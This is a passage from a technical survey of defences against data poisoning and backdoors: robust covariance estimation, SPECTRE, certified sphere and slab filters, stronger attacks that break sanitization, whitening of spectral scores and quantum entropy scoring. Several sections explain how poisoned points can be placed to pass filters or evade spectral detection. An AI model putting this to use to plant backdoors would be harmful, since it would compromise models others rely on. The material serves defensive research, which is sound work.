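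The whitening in step 3 is approximate, so the variance of the clean data can differ from 1 by order ε log(1/ε). The mean filter already allows an excess variance of that order before it deletes any points, so the error of the mean remains of order ε√(log(1/ε)) in Mahalanobis distance.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2016 that when the mean and covariance are estimated together, the estimated normal distribution is within a total variation distance of order ε log^(3/2)(1/ε) of the true one. Li and Ye later improved this to ε log(1/ε). At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.26 and 0.15.

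### The cost of the polynomial step

Searching over quadratic polynomials takes a lot of memory and time. For n points in d dimensions, *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports that a direct implementation needs space of order nd² to store the long vectors, space of order d⁴ to store the matrix of fourth moments, and time of order nd⁴ to compute that matrix.

The largest covariance test by Diakonikolas and colleagues had 20,000 points in 100 dimensions. The matrix has 100 million entries and fills 0.8 GB in double precision, and the long vectors fill another 1.6 GB. They report that they did not have enough memory to test higher dimensions. For the 4,096-dimensional representations that Hayase and colleagues took from a network trained on CIFAR-10, the matrix would fill more than two million gigabytes.

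Hayase and colleagues avoid building the matrix. The filter needs only its top eigenvector, which standard numerical methods can find by multiplying the matrix with a small number of trial vectors. Each multiplication is possible using only the original whitened points:

1. Fold the trial vector into a d × d matrix V.
2. For each point yᵢ, compute the number aᵢ = yᵢᵀVyᵢ.
3. Average the matrices aᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ over all points and subtract tr(V) times the identity.

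Unfolding the result gives exactly the product of the large matrix and the trial vector. Computing this product takes time of order nd² and space of order nd + d². With 5,000 points in 100 dimensions, it takes about 50 million basic operations, compared with 500 billion for building the full matrix. In experiments, the change made the filter several orders of magnitude faster.

### Faster algorithms, 2019–2020

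Theorists studied how the running time grows with the dimension d when the sample is as large as the guarantee requires, which is of order d²/ε² points. Computing the ordinary covariance of that many points takes time of order d⁴/ε² with the simplest method and about d^3.26/ε² with the fastest known matrix multiplication. Cheng and colleagues compare the robust methods with this last figure.

| Method | Growth with dimension | Effect of doubling d |
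|---|---|---|
| Ordinary covariance, not robust | d^3.26 | 10 times as long |
| Filter (2016) | at least d⁵ | at least 32 times |
| Repeated halving of the dimension (2016) | at least d^4.74 | at least 27 times |
| Semidefinite programming (2019) | d^3.26 | 10 times |
| Quantum entropy scores (2020) | d^3.26 | 10 times |

The 2019 method of Cheng and colleagues estimates the mean of the d² products directly and handles their unknown fourth moments by successive refinement. It starts with a matrix known to be larger than the true covariance in every direction, possibly by a huge factor. Whitening with this upper bound gives clean data a variance of at most 1 in every direction, so the quadratic expressions have a variance of at most 2. A mean estimator for data with bounded covariance then yields a better upper bound, and the procedure repeats.

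Each round multiplies the excess by roughly √ε. With ε = 0.001 and all constants set to 1, an upper bound that starts 1,000 times too large is 33 times too large after one round, 2 times after two and 1.06 times after three. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the dimension and of the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

These rounds alone cannot reduce the relative error below order √ε, because they use only an upper bound on the fourth moments. Once the error reaches that order, the whitened clean data are nearly standard normal, so their fourth moments are nearly known. Cheng and colleagues then switch to a more accurate mean estimator, which turns an error of τ into one of order √(ετ) + ε log(1/ε). In the example with ε = 0.001, the error falls from 0.032 to 0.013 and then to 0.010. The gain is much smaller at the poison rates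 common in backdoor experiments. At ε = 0.05, for example, √ε is 0.22 and ε log(1/ε) is 0.15.

In each round, the algorithm guesses the mean of the products and searches for weights on the points that keep the weighted spread around the guess small in every direction. If it finds such weights, the weighted average is accurate; otherwise, the calculation gives a direction in which to move the guess. Both searches are semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. Like the later implementation by Hayase and colleagues, the solver avoids writing out the d²-dimensional vectors, a step that alone would take time of order d⁴/ε².

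The disadvantage is that the running time, of order d^3.26/ε⁸ up to logarithmic factors, grows quickly as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε⁸ is about 26 billion, whereas the running time for the ordinary covariance has a factor of 1/ε² = 400. Li and Ye call this dependence prohibitive even for moderately small ε. They kept the two phases of refinement but replaced the semidefinite programs with the quantum entropy scores that Dong and colleagues had introduced for the mean. For the more accurate estimate, the original analysis of these scores assumed an exact identity covariance and sub-Gaussian tails. The products meet neither condition exactly, so Li and Ye extended the analysis to an approximate identity covariance and exponential tails.

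Their algorithm takes as long as computing the ordinary covariance, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor of log κ, and has the same error of order ε log(1/ε). A substantially faster robust method would also be a faster way to compute the ordinary covariance of clean data, which are a special case.

Both results concern growth rates, and the constants could be large. To estimate a robust covariance for their 2021 defence, Hayase and colleagues cited both algorithms but used the older filter with the implicit matrix products. They reduced the number of dimensions first, because 5,000 images per label are far too few to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions.

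## Sphere and slab filters with certified loss bounds, 2017–2018

The guarantees in the last two sections concern an estimated mean or covariance, but a defender who filters training data ultimately cares about the errors of the model trained on what remains. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to calculate a certificate for a particular data set and filter. The certificate is an upper bound on how far any adversary can raise the loss of a linear classifier after the defender has removed outliers. Tests against known attacks cannot provide such a bound, because a stronger attack may exist.

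A linear classifier labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of θ·x, where θ is a vector of weights. Steinhardt and colleagues used support vector machines, which choose θ to keep the average hinge loss low. For an example with label y, this loss is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ·x).

The hinge loss on an example x is zero if x lies on the correct side of the decision boundary by a sufficient margin, and at least 1 if x lies on the wrong side. The average hinge loss is therefore never smaller than the share of errors. If it is 0.07, the classifier gets at most 7% of the examples wrong.

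The adversary sees all n clean examples, knows the filter and the training method, and adds εn poisoned examples, but cannot change or delete clean ones. In this section, ε is the ratio of poisoned examples to clean examples across both labels, so ε = 30% means that 23% of the whole training set is poisoned. The adversary aims to raise the average loss on ordinary test data, which a backdoor attack does not try to raise.

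### The two filters

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the centroids (means) of the positive and negative examples. For an example with label y, μ_y is the centroid of its own class and μ_−y that of the other. The sphere filter keeps the example if it is close enough to its own centroid:

|x − μ_y| ≤ r_y.

The slab filter looks only at the example's position along the line through the two centroids, and keeps it if

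|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y.

The defender sets the thresholds r_y and s_y to remove a chosen share of the data. The examples that could pass both filters form the feasible set F.

Suppose two classes of two-dimensional data have centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Around each centroid, the standard deviation is 0.5 along the line between the centroids and 1.5 perpendicular to it. Let the sphere radius r be 3 and the slab threshold s be 4 for both classes. Because the centroids are 4 apart, the slab filter keeps points that are within 1 of their centroid along the line. If the clean data are normal, the two filters together keep about 91% of them.

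An adversary now places a positively labelled point at (−1, 0), on the negative side. The sphere filter keeps it because it is exactly 3 from the positive centroid, but the slab filter deletes it. A positive point at (1, 2.8) passes both filters, since it is 2.97 from its centroid and 1 away along the line between the centroids. Neither filter uses the covariance of the data; the sphere filter limits movement equally in all directions, and the slab filter blocks movement towards the other class.

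### Deriving the certificate

Let C(θ) be the average loss on the clean training examples. The derivation has five steps.

1. Replace the test loss with C(θ). The two are close if the clean sample is large and the weights are not too large.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned examples that pass the filter. The hinge loss is never negative, so this sum is at least C(θ).
3. Assume that the filter deletes no clean examples. Training then picks the θ that minimises exactly the sum from step 2. The highest value that an adversary can force with a set P of εn feasible examples is M = max_P min_θ [C(θ) + (1/n) Σ_P ℓ(θ; x, y)], where Σ_P denotes the sum over P.
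4. Exchange the maximum and the minimum. In M, the adversary chooses P first and the defender then fits θ. If the adversary could choose P after seeing θ, the result could only be higher. For a known θ, the worst choice of P puts every poisoned example at the feasible point with the highest loss. So M is at most min_θ U(θ), where U(θ) = C(θ) + ε max_F ℓ(θ; x, y), and max_F denotes the maximum over the feasible set.
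5. Search for the θ with the lowest U(θ). Every θ gives a valid upper bound on M, so the search can stop at any time.

Step 4 replaces a search over all possible poisoned sets with a search for a single point. With the hinge loss and these two filters, finding that point means minimising a linear function over a convex region, once for each label.

With θ = (1, 0) in the two-dimensional example, the clean loss is about 0.004. The first coordinate is at least 1 for every feasible positive point and at most −1 for every feasible negative point, so the highest feasible loss is zero. The certificate is therefore about 0.004 for any number of poisoned examples. With the sphere filter alone, the positive point at (−1, 0) would be feasible and have a loss of 2. At ε = 30%, U(θ) would then be 0.60, and the best θ would lower it only to about 0.5.

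For the search in step 5, Steinhardt and colleagues used online learning, in which a model changes a little after each new example. Their algorithm starts from θ = 0 and runs for εn rounds. In each round it finds the feasible point with the highest loss, records U(θ), and adjusts θ to reduce the combined loss on that point and the clean data. The lowest recorded U(θ) is the certificate. The points it finds also form a candidate attack, and the training loss under this attack is a lower bound on M.

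The gap between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its successive choices of θ did per round than the best single θ in hindsight. For a convex loss, the average regret can fall at least as fast as 1/√(εn), so the bounds converge as the amount of data grows. The exchange in step 4 is valid for any loss, but convexity matters because it closes this gap and because step 3 assumes that training finds the minimum.

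### When the bound holds

Steps 1 and 3 are approximations, so the certificate depends on two conditions.

The clean training loss must be close to the test loss for every θ that an adversary could induce, or the adversary could make the model overfit. Steinhardt and colleagues rule this out by limiting the length of θ to at most ρ. If no input is longer than R, then with 95% probability the two losses differ by at most ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(20)/2n)) for all permitted θ. This is 0.028ρR for 13,007 examples and 0.076ρR for 1,800, the sizes of their two image data sets. Because no example can have zero loss unless ρR is at least 1, the permitted difference for the smaller set is about as large as the certificate, and the measured test errors are better evidence that the approximation works.

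The second condition is that removing clean outliers hardly changes the trained model. The filter can still delete many examples. Steinhardt and colleagues give 30% as a possible share, which does no harm if the classifier would be nearly the same with those examples put back. Tighter thresholds shrink the feasible set and lower the certificate, but they also make the filter more likely to discard examples important for training the classifier.

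Computing the certificate also requires the clean data, which a defender with a poisoned training set does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues present the certificate as a tool for choosing a defence at the design stage, using known data sets, and not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

### Centroids computed from poisoned data

The filters so far use the true centroids, which no adversary can influence. Steinhardt and colleagues call such a filter an oracle. A defender can approximate one with a trusted sample. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), for example, considers filters built from a clean initial data set. Without a trusted sample, the defender must compute the centroids from the poisoned data, so the adversary can move the filter.

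In the two-dimensional example with equally large classes, poisoned points can make up 37.5% of the positive examples when ε = 30%. Suppose they all lie at (−1, 2.5). The filter with the true centroids deletes them because they are 3 away from their centroid along the line between the centroids. However, they shift the computed positive centroid from (2, 0) to about (0.9, 0.9), which shortens and tilts that line. With this centroid and the same thresholds r and s, both filters keep the poisoned points, although a correct classifier would put them on the negative side.

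The certificate is weaker in this setting because the feasible set depends on the poisoned examples. The worst attack no longer puts them all at one point. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that four points are enough for a two-class support vector machine, and they used convex optimisation to find the best positions for a given division of the examples among the four. But they chose the divisions at random, so the search can miss the worst one and return a bound that is too low. The set of feasible attacks is also not convex, since the average of two feasible attacks may be infeasible. The upper bound is therefore not guaranteed to equal the loss from the best attack found.

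A robust mean estimate like those described earlier would limit how far the centroids move, at least at low poison rates. Steinhardt and colleagues cite the 2016 work but did not test centroids estimated this way.

### Results on images and text

MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 784 pixels each. Dogfish has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, which Steinhardt and colleagues represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, with one coordinate for each of 89,527 words. All results below use the sphere and slab filters together.

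| Data set | Centroids | ε | Test error without poison | Test error under attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tight |
| MNIST-1-7 | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% | not tight |
| Dogfish | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% | not tight |

With the true centroids, the upper and lower bounds on the training loss nearly coincided for both image datasets, so no other attack could have raised that loss much further. Two simpler attacks, one that flips labels and one that follows the gradient of the test loss, were clearly less effective than the candidate attack, so a defender who tested only those two would have overestimated the filter's protection.

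The 40% error on MNIST-1-7 shows how much the 7% certificate depends on using the true centroids. The difference is small at low poison rates. For ε up to 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image sets with centroids estimated from the poisoned data, and the highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12.

On IMDB, 3% poison nearly doubled the error even though the filter used the true centroids. The upper bound was far above what the attack achieved, partly because it allowed fractional word counts, which real text cannot have. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the many words that carry no information about the label. Each such word gives the adversary another direction in which to move poisoned points without separating the classes any further. If the centroids in the two-dimensional example were closer together, at 0.5 and −0.5 on the first axis,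 a slab of the same width would admit positive points as far over as −0.5, the centre of the negative class.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later measured this effect in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They projected each data set onto the weight vector of the clean classifier, then compared the distance between the class means with the standard deviation within the classes and with the width of the region where poison could be placed. On MNIST-1-7, the means were 6.25 standard deviations apart, and the distance between them was 23% of the region's width. On Enron, a set of spam and ordinary emails, they were 1.18 standard deviations apart, and the distance was 1% of the width. With ε = 3% and no filter, the best attacks added 2.4 percentage points to the error on MNIST-1-7 and 31.9 on Enron.

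At this poison rate, then, MNIST-1-7 resists attack mostly because of the data, not the filter. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters only reduced the error under attack from 34.8% to 28.8%. Suya and colleagues note that their measurements show a correlation across data sets but do not prove that these quantities cause the difference.

### Attacks on several filters, 2018

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested attacks against five filters, all computed from the poisoned data. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three discard, respectively, points far from their nearest neighbours, points with a high training loss, and points far from the subspace that contains most of the data's variation. Each filter removed 5% of each class. The adversary did not know which filter the defender would use, so an attack counted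 as successful only if it worked against all five.

With ε = 3%, coordinated poisoned examples raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, from 12% to 29% on IMDB, and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish. The error on MNIST-1-7 barely changed. These results are consistent with the 2017 certificates, which gave low loss bounds for the two image sets but not for the two text sets. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried all failed against the filters, so testing with only those attacks would have made the filters look much safer than they were.

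The adversary in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the details of training. When the defender trained with a different loss function than the adversary had assumed, the filter based on training loss became much more effective, but the attacks still worked against the other filters. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) excluded the sphere and slab filters from its comparison as not viable, citing their failure on IMDB.

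Koh and colleagues doubted that better outlier detectors would solve the problem, because even a defender who knows the clean distribution perfectly cannot stop an adversary from adding plausible points that all pull in the same direction. The first section described this weakness in distance cut-offs. Excess variance can still reveal such a group, but the subspace filter in the 2018 experiments does not use this signal. It deletes points far from the subspace spanned by the directions of largest variance, so a group large enough to create one of those directions ends up closer to the subspace, even as its spectral score rises.

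Koh and colleagues saw more promise in methods with proven guarantees, such as Sever (discussed later), which applies the filter to a model's gradients.

### Why the certificate does not cover backdoors in deep networks

The certificate limits the average loss on ordinary test data, which a backdoor does not raise, so a certified loss close to zero is compatible with an attack success rate of 100%. In the two-dimensional example, a third coordinate can serve as a trigger if it is 0 for all clean data and an adversary sets it to 1. The classifiers θ = (1, 0, 0) and θ = (1, 0, 3) then label clean data identically and have the same clean loss of 0.004. But a typical negative input with the trigger, (−2, 0, 1), gets a score of −2 from the first and +1 from the second, so the second classifier has a backdoor.

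Step 1 of the derivation would fail if we tried to bound the loss on triggered inputs instead, because the clean training data contain no such inputs. A low loss on the clean data is therefore no evidence of a low loss on triggered inputs.

Deep networks also pose a problem because their loss is not a convex function of their weights. Training may stop at a poor local minimum, and Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an adversary could try to cause this. The trained network's loss can then exceed the minimum over θ, on which the bound depends. The Dogfish experiment avoided this problem because the network had been trained beforehand and only the linear classifier learned from poisoned data. In the procedure of Tran and colleagues, the network that produces the representations was itself trained on poisoned data. The adversary can therefore influence the positions of both clean and poisoned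 points, and there is no fixed feasible set to search.

Later certificates for neural networks follow the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the weights that training could reach under any permitted change to the data. These bounds are valid but can be very loose, so a robust model may not be certified. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) remove the looseness in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by writing the data changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Their framework allows for a backdoor as the adversary's goal, but each result holds only for one random initialisation and one order of the training data, and they achieved exact certification only for small linear models.

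## Why whitening exposes weakly separated poisons, 2018–2021

The spectral score of Tran and colleagues uses only the direction in which the whole data set varies most. It works if poisoned and clean examples lie far apart along that direction. A lemma in their 2018 paper guarantees this when the distance between the two groups is large compared with the data's widest spread. Poisoned examples that fall far short of this condition can still differ clearly from clean ones in a direction where clean examples vary little. Whitening with the covariance of the clean data exposes such examples, but using the covariance of the whole data set does not, because that levels out the excess variance they cause.

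### The separability lemma

Suppose a share 1 − ε of the points comes from a clean distribution and a share ε from a poisoned one. Let Δ be the difference between their means, and let v be the top eigenvector of the mixture's covariance. Tran and colleagues call the two groups ε-spectrally separable if some cut-off t meets two conditions:

- fewer than a share ε of the clean points lie more than t from the overall mean along v;
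- fewer than a share ε of the poisoned points lie less than t from it.

At ε = 0.05, deleting everything beyond the cut-off removes more than 95% of the poisoned points and less than 5% of the clean ones. The lemma states that the groups are separable if neither distribution has a variance above σ² in any direction and

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

At ε = 0.05 the right-hand side is 120σ², so the means must be about 11σ apart. The proof has two steps.

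1. The top eigenvector points roughly along Δ. The difference between the means adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance along Δ, so the largest variance in the mixture is at least that much. The variance along v is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)². Because v is the direction of largest variance, the second quantity cannot be smaller than the first. With the lemma's condition, this gives (v·Δ)² ≥ ⅔|Δ|² ≥ 4σ²/ε, so the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.
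2. Few points lie far from the mean of their own group. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share σ²/s² of any distribution with variance σ² lies more than s from its mean. For s = σ/√ε this share is ε. Along v, all but a share ε of each group therefore lies within σ/√ε of its own mean, and the two intervals do not overlap.

The result is limited to small ε because the score uses the distance from the overall mean, which lies between the two groups. This multiplies the usable gap by 1 − 2ε, a factor that the published proof leaves out. A direct calculation shows that the constant 6 is just large enough to offset this factor up to ε = 5%. At 10%, the same argument needs a constant of about 7.4. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. Their finite-sample version requires 10σ²/ε and on the order of d log n/ε points.

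The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with the given variance, including some with far heavier tails than the normal. In the earlier example in 10,000 dimensions, |Δ|² is 100, less than the required 120, but the top eigenvector still points exactly along the shift.

The figures that Tran and colleagues published for planes labelled as birds also fall short of the condition. The planes moved the mean representation by 6.19. If this was the attack with 500 planes and 5,000 birds, the distance between the planes' mean and the birds' mean was 11 times that, or 68, so |Δ|² was about 4,640. The largest singular value of the clean representations, 1,194, corresponds to a variance of 1,194²/5,000 = 285, for which the lemma requires |Δ|² to be about 18,800. Tran and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their filter worked even though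 |Δ|² was about a quarter of the required value.

### A shift in a narrow direction

The lemma's σ² is the largest variance in any direction, and that direction may differ from the direction of the shift. Suppose again that the points form a cloud around a town, with a clean variance of 100 from east to west and 1 from north to south. A poisoned group with the same covariance makes up 5% of all points and lies 12 km further north. This example and its variants below are illustrative calculations, not published experiments.

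On a map, the poisoned group is plainly separate, 12 standard deviations north of the clean points. But the lemma requires |Δ|² to be at least 6 × 100/0.05 = 12,000, and here it is 144. The mixture's north–south variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 144 = 7.84, while its east–west variance is still 100. The top eigenvector therefore points east, and the two groups have the same distribution along that direction. A filter that deletes the 7.5% of points with the highest spectral scores removes about 7.5% of the poisoned points, no better than random deletion. The group would have to lie about 46 km north for the top eigenvector to point north.

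The filter can do worse than random deletion. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) describes a case in which all the poisoned examples have the same representation. In the town, they would all lie at one spot 12 km due north. Their projection on the east–west axis would be zero, the lowest possible score, so the filter would delete only clean points and raise the poison rate from 5% to 5.4%.

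With only two directions, the defender could look at both, but a network's representation can have thousands, with very different variances. A variance of 7.84 is suspicious only to someone who knows that the clean value is 1.

Hayase and colleagues found this problem in real networks. In one of their attacks, each of 250 poisoned images carried one of two trigger pixels. The poisoned representations looked like clean ones along the two directions of largest variance, but were separated from them in another plane, where the representations varied less. The researchers report that such low-variance shifts made the unwhitened score fail under most of the attacks they tested.

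Greater variety among the clean examples does not always cause this failure. Tran and colleagues merged the labels "cat" and "dog" into a single label, "pets", to increase the clean variance, and then added cars labelled as pets. Their filter removed every poisoned image in all eight attacks. The largest clean variance causes this failure only when it exceeds the variance along the shift, including the variance the poison adds. Unwhitened scores also remain in use, as in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which flags examples by their projection on the top singular vector of the raw representations.

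### Whitening with the clean covariance

Let Σ_c be the covariance of the clean data, and suppose for now that the defender knows it and the clean mean. Whitening gives the clean points the identity matrix I as their covariance, and the difference between the group means becomes

δ = Σ_c^(−1/2)Δ.

If P is the covariance of the poisoned points after whitening, the identity behind the mean filter gives the mixture the covariance

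(1 − ε)I + εP + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

When the poisoned points have the same covariance as the clean ones, P is also the identity, and the expression simplifies to

I + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

The variance is now 1 + ε(1 − ε)|δ|² along the shift and 1 in every perpendicular direction. With unlimited data, the top eigenvector therefore points along the shift, however small.

In the town, the shift is still 12 after whitening, but no direction has a clean variance above 1. The lemma now requires |δ|² to be at least 120, and it is 144. The variance of the clean and poisoned data together is 7.84 from north to south and 1 from east to west, so the top eigenvector points north, where the two groups are 12 standard deviations apart.

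The length |δ| is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means. Unlike |Δ|, it does not depend on the units of the data. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, point out that rotating or rescaling the data does not affect outlier detection based on such distances. This matters for neural networks because the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. Multiplying one activation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This rescaling can turn the top eigenvector of the raw representations towards that activation, but it does not change |δ|.

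In *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008), Brubaker and Vempala had made a similar argument about separating two normal populations without labels. Earlier spectral methods required the means to be further apart than the largest standard deviation in any direction. Two populations shaped like parallel pancakes can fail this requirement even when a flat boundary separates them completely. Brubaker and Vempala argued that the requirement should depend only on the variance in the separating direction.

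Projecting the whitened data on δ is the same as projecting the original data on Σ_c^(−1)Δ, the direction in which the two means are separated by the most standard deviations of the clean data. This direction can differ from the line between the means. The two coincide in the town example, but for a diagonal shift of 12 km east and 12 km north, the best direction is almost due north.

If the data are normal, a much smaller shift than the lemma requires is enough. Wang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model, but their analysis also covers poisoned examples in an ordinary training set. They assumed a small ε, a sample of order d²/ε³ up to logarithmic factors, and normal clean and poisoned representations, with the poisoned ones less spread out in every direction. They proved that robust whitening followed by filtering can then reduce the poison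 rate from ε to order ε³, or any chosen higher power, provided that |δ| is at least a constant times √(log(1/ε)). They do not specify the constant, which grows with the chosen power. At ε = 0.05, √(log(1/ε)) is 1.7, whereas the 2018 lemma requires a |δ| of 11.

After robust whitening, some clean directions may still have excess variance of order ε log(1/ε), where ε is the poison rate. A shift δ between the clean and poisoned means adds variance ε(1 − ε)|δ|² in its own direction. Both quantities contain a factor of ε, so the shift dominates once |δ|² is several times log(1/ε), a threshold that depends only weakly on the poison rate.

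### Why the ordinary covariance does not work

The simplest substitute for the clean covariance is the covariance of all the points, clean and poisoned together. Whitening with it makes the variance of the whole data set 1 in every direction, so the top eigenvector is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues note that in high dimensions, an arbitrary direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the shift. In 100 dimensions, projecting onto such a direction typically preserves about a tenth of the distance between the means.

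Ordinary whitening also limits how far apart the means can be. Let δ′ be the difference between them after ordinary whitening, and let A and B be the covariances of the clean and poisoned points. Then

I = (1 − ε)A + εB + ε(1 − ε)δ′δ′ᵀ.

Brubaker and Vempala use the same identity. Along δ′ the left side is 1, and neither A nor B can contribute a negative variance. So ε(1 − ε)|δ′|² is at most 1, which gives

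|δ′| ≤ 1/√(ε(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.05, the distance between the two groups after whitening is at most 4.6, whatever the original distance. If the groups have the same covariance, the distance is exactly |δ|/√(1 + ε(1 − ε)|δ|²). For the town, where |δ| = 12, this is 12/√7.84 ≈ 4.3.

| The town after | no whitening | whitening with the clean covariance | whitening with the ordinary covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
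| North–south variance of all points | 7.84 | 7.84 | 1 |
| East–west variance of all points | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between the means | 12 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Clean standard deviation, north–south | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Direction of the top eigenvector | east | north | arbitrary |

Ordinary whitening shrinks the clean points' north–south standard deviation and the distance between the means by the same factor, so the groups are still 12 clean standard deviations apart. But the defender can no longer use excess variance to find the direction that separates them.

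Other properties of the data can in principle reveal it. Brubaker and Vempala whiten the whole data set, then give each point a weight that falls with its distance from the centre. The larger group lies closer to the centre and gains weight, so the weighted mean moves towards it along the line between the two means. They prove that this works for two normal populations if the separation, in standard deviations, is at least of order 1/w², where w is a lower bound on the smaller group's share. If w is 5%, 1/w² is 400, far more than the 12 in the example. The covariance filter described earlier also uses more than the variance, since it checks for inflated fourth powers.

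Statisticians call the failure of the ordinary covariance "masking" because the outliers make their own Mahalanobis distances small, as *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) explains. Hubert and colleagues demonstrate this with measurements of 13 constituents in 59 Italian wines. Seven wines clearly stand out with a robust covariance, but ordinary Mahalanobis distances flag none of them. The robust estimate starts from the most tightly concentrated subset containing at least half of the points.

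### Distances in 100 dimensions

A defender without a reliable direction can still measure each whitened point's distance from the centre. In two dimensions, this distance distinguishes poisoned points from clean ones even after ordinary whitening. In the town, the average squared distance is about 18 for the poisoned points and about 1.2 for the clean ones.

If we add 98 directions in which the two groups have the same normal distribution and whiten with the clean covariance, the squared distance from the clean mean averages 100 for clean points and 244 for poisoned points. The standard deviation for clean points is 14.1, so the difference of 144 is about ten standard deviations.

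After ordinary whitening, the squared distance from the overall mean averages 99.2 for clean points (standard deviation 14.1) and 115.7 for poisoned points, a difference of only about 1.2 standard deviations. Deleting the 7.5% of points furthest from the centre leaves about two thirds of the poisoned points. After whitening with the clean covariance, the same rule removes nearly all of them.

Moving the poisoned group further away barely helps a defender who uses the ordinary covariance. Because |δ′| has an upper limit, the difference between the two groups' average squared distances cannot exceed (1 − 2ε)/(ε(1 − ε)), which is 18.9 at ε = 0.05. The standard deviation of the clean points' squared distance grows as √(2d). Beyond about 180 dimensions, the difference is therefore less than one standard deviation, however far the poisoned group is from the clean points.

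A robust estimate of the clean covariance gives a defender most of the benefit of knowing the clean covariance itself. In one attack that Hayase and colleagues tested, SPECTRE found 249 of 250 poisoned images, compared with 203 using ordinary whitening and 131 without whitening.

### When whitening does not help

Whitening cannot separate groups that are close in Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the poisoned group lies 12 km east of the clean points instead of north. |Δ|² is 144 as before, but |δ| is only 1.2, because the east–west standard deviation is 10. The top eigenvector points east with or without whitening, so the defender finds the right direction, but the groups overlap so much that deleting the 7.5% of points with the highest scores removes only about a quarter of the poisoned ones.

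With a finite sample, whitening can even hide such a shift. It reduces the variance along the shift from about 107 to 1.07, compared with 1 in the other directions. But in a sample of 5,000 normal points in 100 dimensions, sampling noise alone raises the largest whitened variance to about 1.3, so the top eigenvector will probably point in some other direction. Without whitening, it would have pointed along the shift if the other 99 directions had a variance of 1.

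Whitening also magnifies harmless deviations in directions where the clean data hardly vary. If an activation has a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening multiplies it by 100. A clean image whose activation differs from the average by 0.2 then lies 20 units from the centre, further than the poisoned group in the town. Such deviations would be extremely rare in normally distributed data, but real representations have much heavier tails in some directions.

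Hayase and colleagues faced a trade-off in choosing how many dimensions to keep. Weak poisons may show up only in low-variance directions, but including too many of these directions can make the robust covariance estimate fail. Their defence worked well against one attack with 500 poisoned images only when it used about 55 dimensions or fewer, but it needed at least 85 against another attack with 31 poisoned images.

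A poor estimate of the clean covariance can hide the poison or create a false signal. If the estimated variance along the shift is too high, whitening hides part of the shift, as it does with the ordinary covariance. If the estimate is too low in some other direction, whitening creates a false signal there. For example, if the estimate is 0.01 where the true variance is 1, the clean points have a variance of 100 after whitening, and the top eigenvector points in that direction instead of towards the poison. Hubert and colleagues call an estimated variance's fall to near zero implosion. To limit sampling noise, they recommend more than five observations per dimension for their estimator, which would allow fewer than 1,000 dimensions for 5,000 images.

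Moderate errors in the covariance estimate do little harm when the shift is large. Suppose the estimated variance is 15% too high along the shift in the town example and 15% too low in some other direction. The whitened variances are then 6.8 along the shift and 1.18 in the other direction, so the top eigenvector still points towards the poisoned group. If |δ| is only 2, the same errors give 1.03 along the shift and 1.18 in the other direction, so the top eigenvector no longer points along the shift.

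## Quantum entropy scoring, 2019

Whitening with a good estimate of the clean covariance makes poisoned examples show up as excess variance, but that excess may lie along several directions. An adversary can use several triggers, each shifting a separate group of examples. The spectral score uses only the top eigenvector, so it can miss every group but one. Squared distance from the mean weights all directions equally, and in high dimensions it misses groups with a small shared shift.

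The quantum entropy (QUE) score of Dong and colleagues lies between these two extremes. It uses every direction, but weights each by an exponential function of its variance. They used the same idea to build a robust mean estimator whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data.

### Deriving the score

Let Σ be the covariance of all points, clean and bad, after any whitening. The derivation looks for a set of weighted directions that covers as much of the excess variance as possible. Take d perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_d of length one, with weights p₁, …, p_d that are not negative and add up to one. The matrix

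U = p₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + p_d v_d v_dᵀ

stores both the directions and the weights. Matrices of this form are exactly the positive semidefinite matrices (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalue) of trace one. The average variance along the directions, weighted by the p's, is ⟨U, Σ⟩, the sum of the products of corresponding entries of U and Σ.

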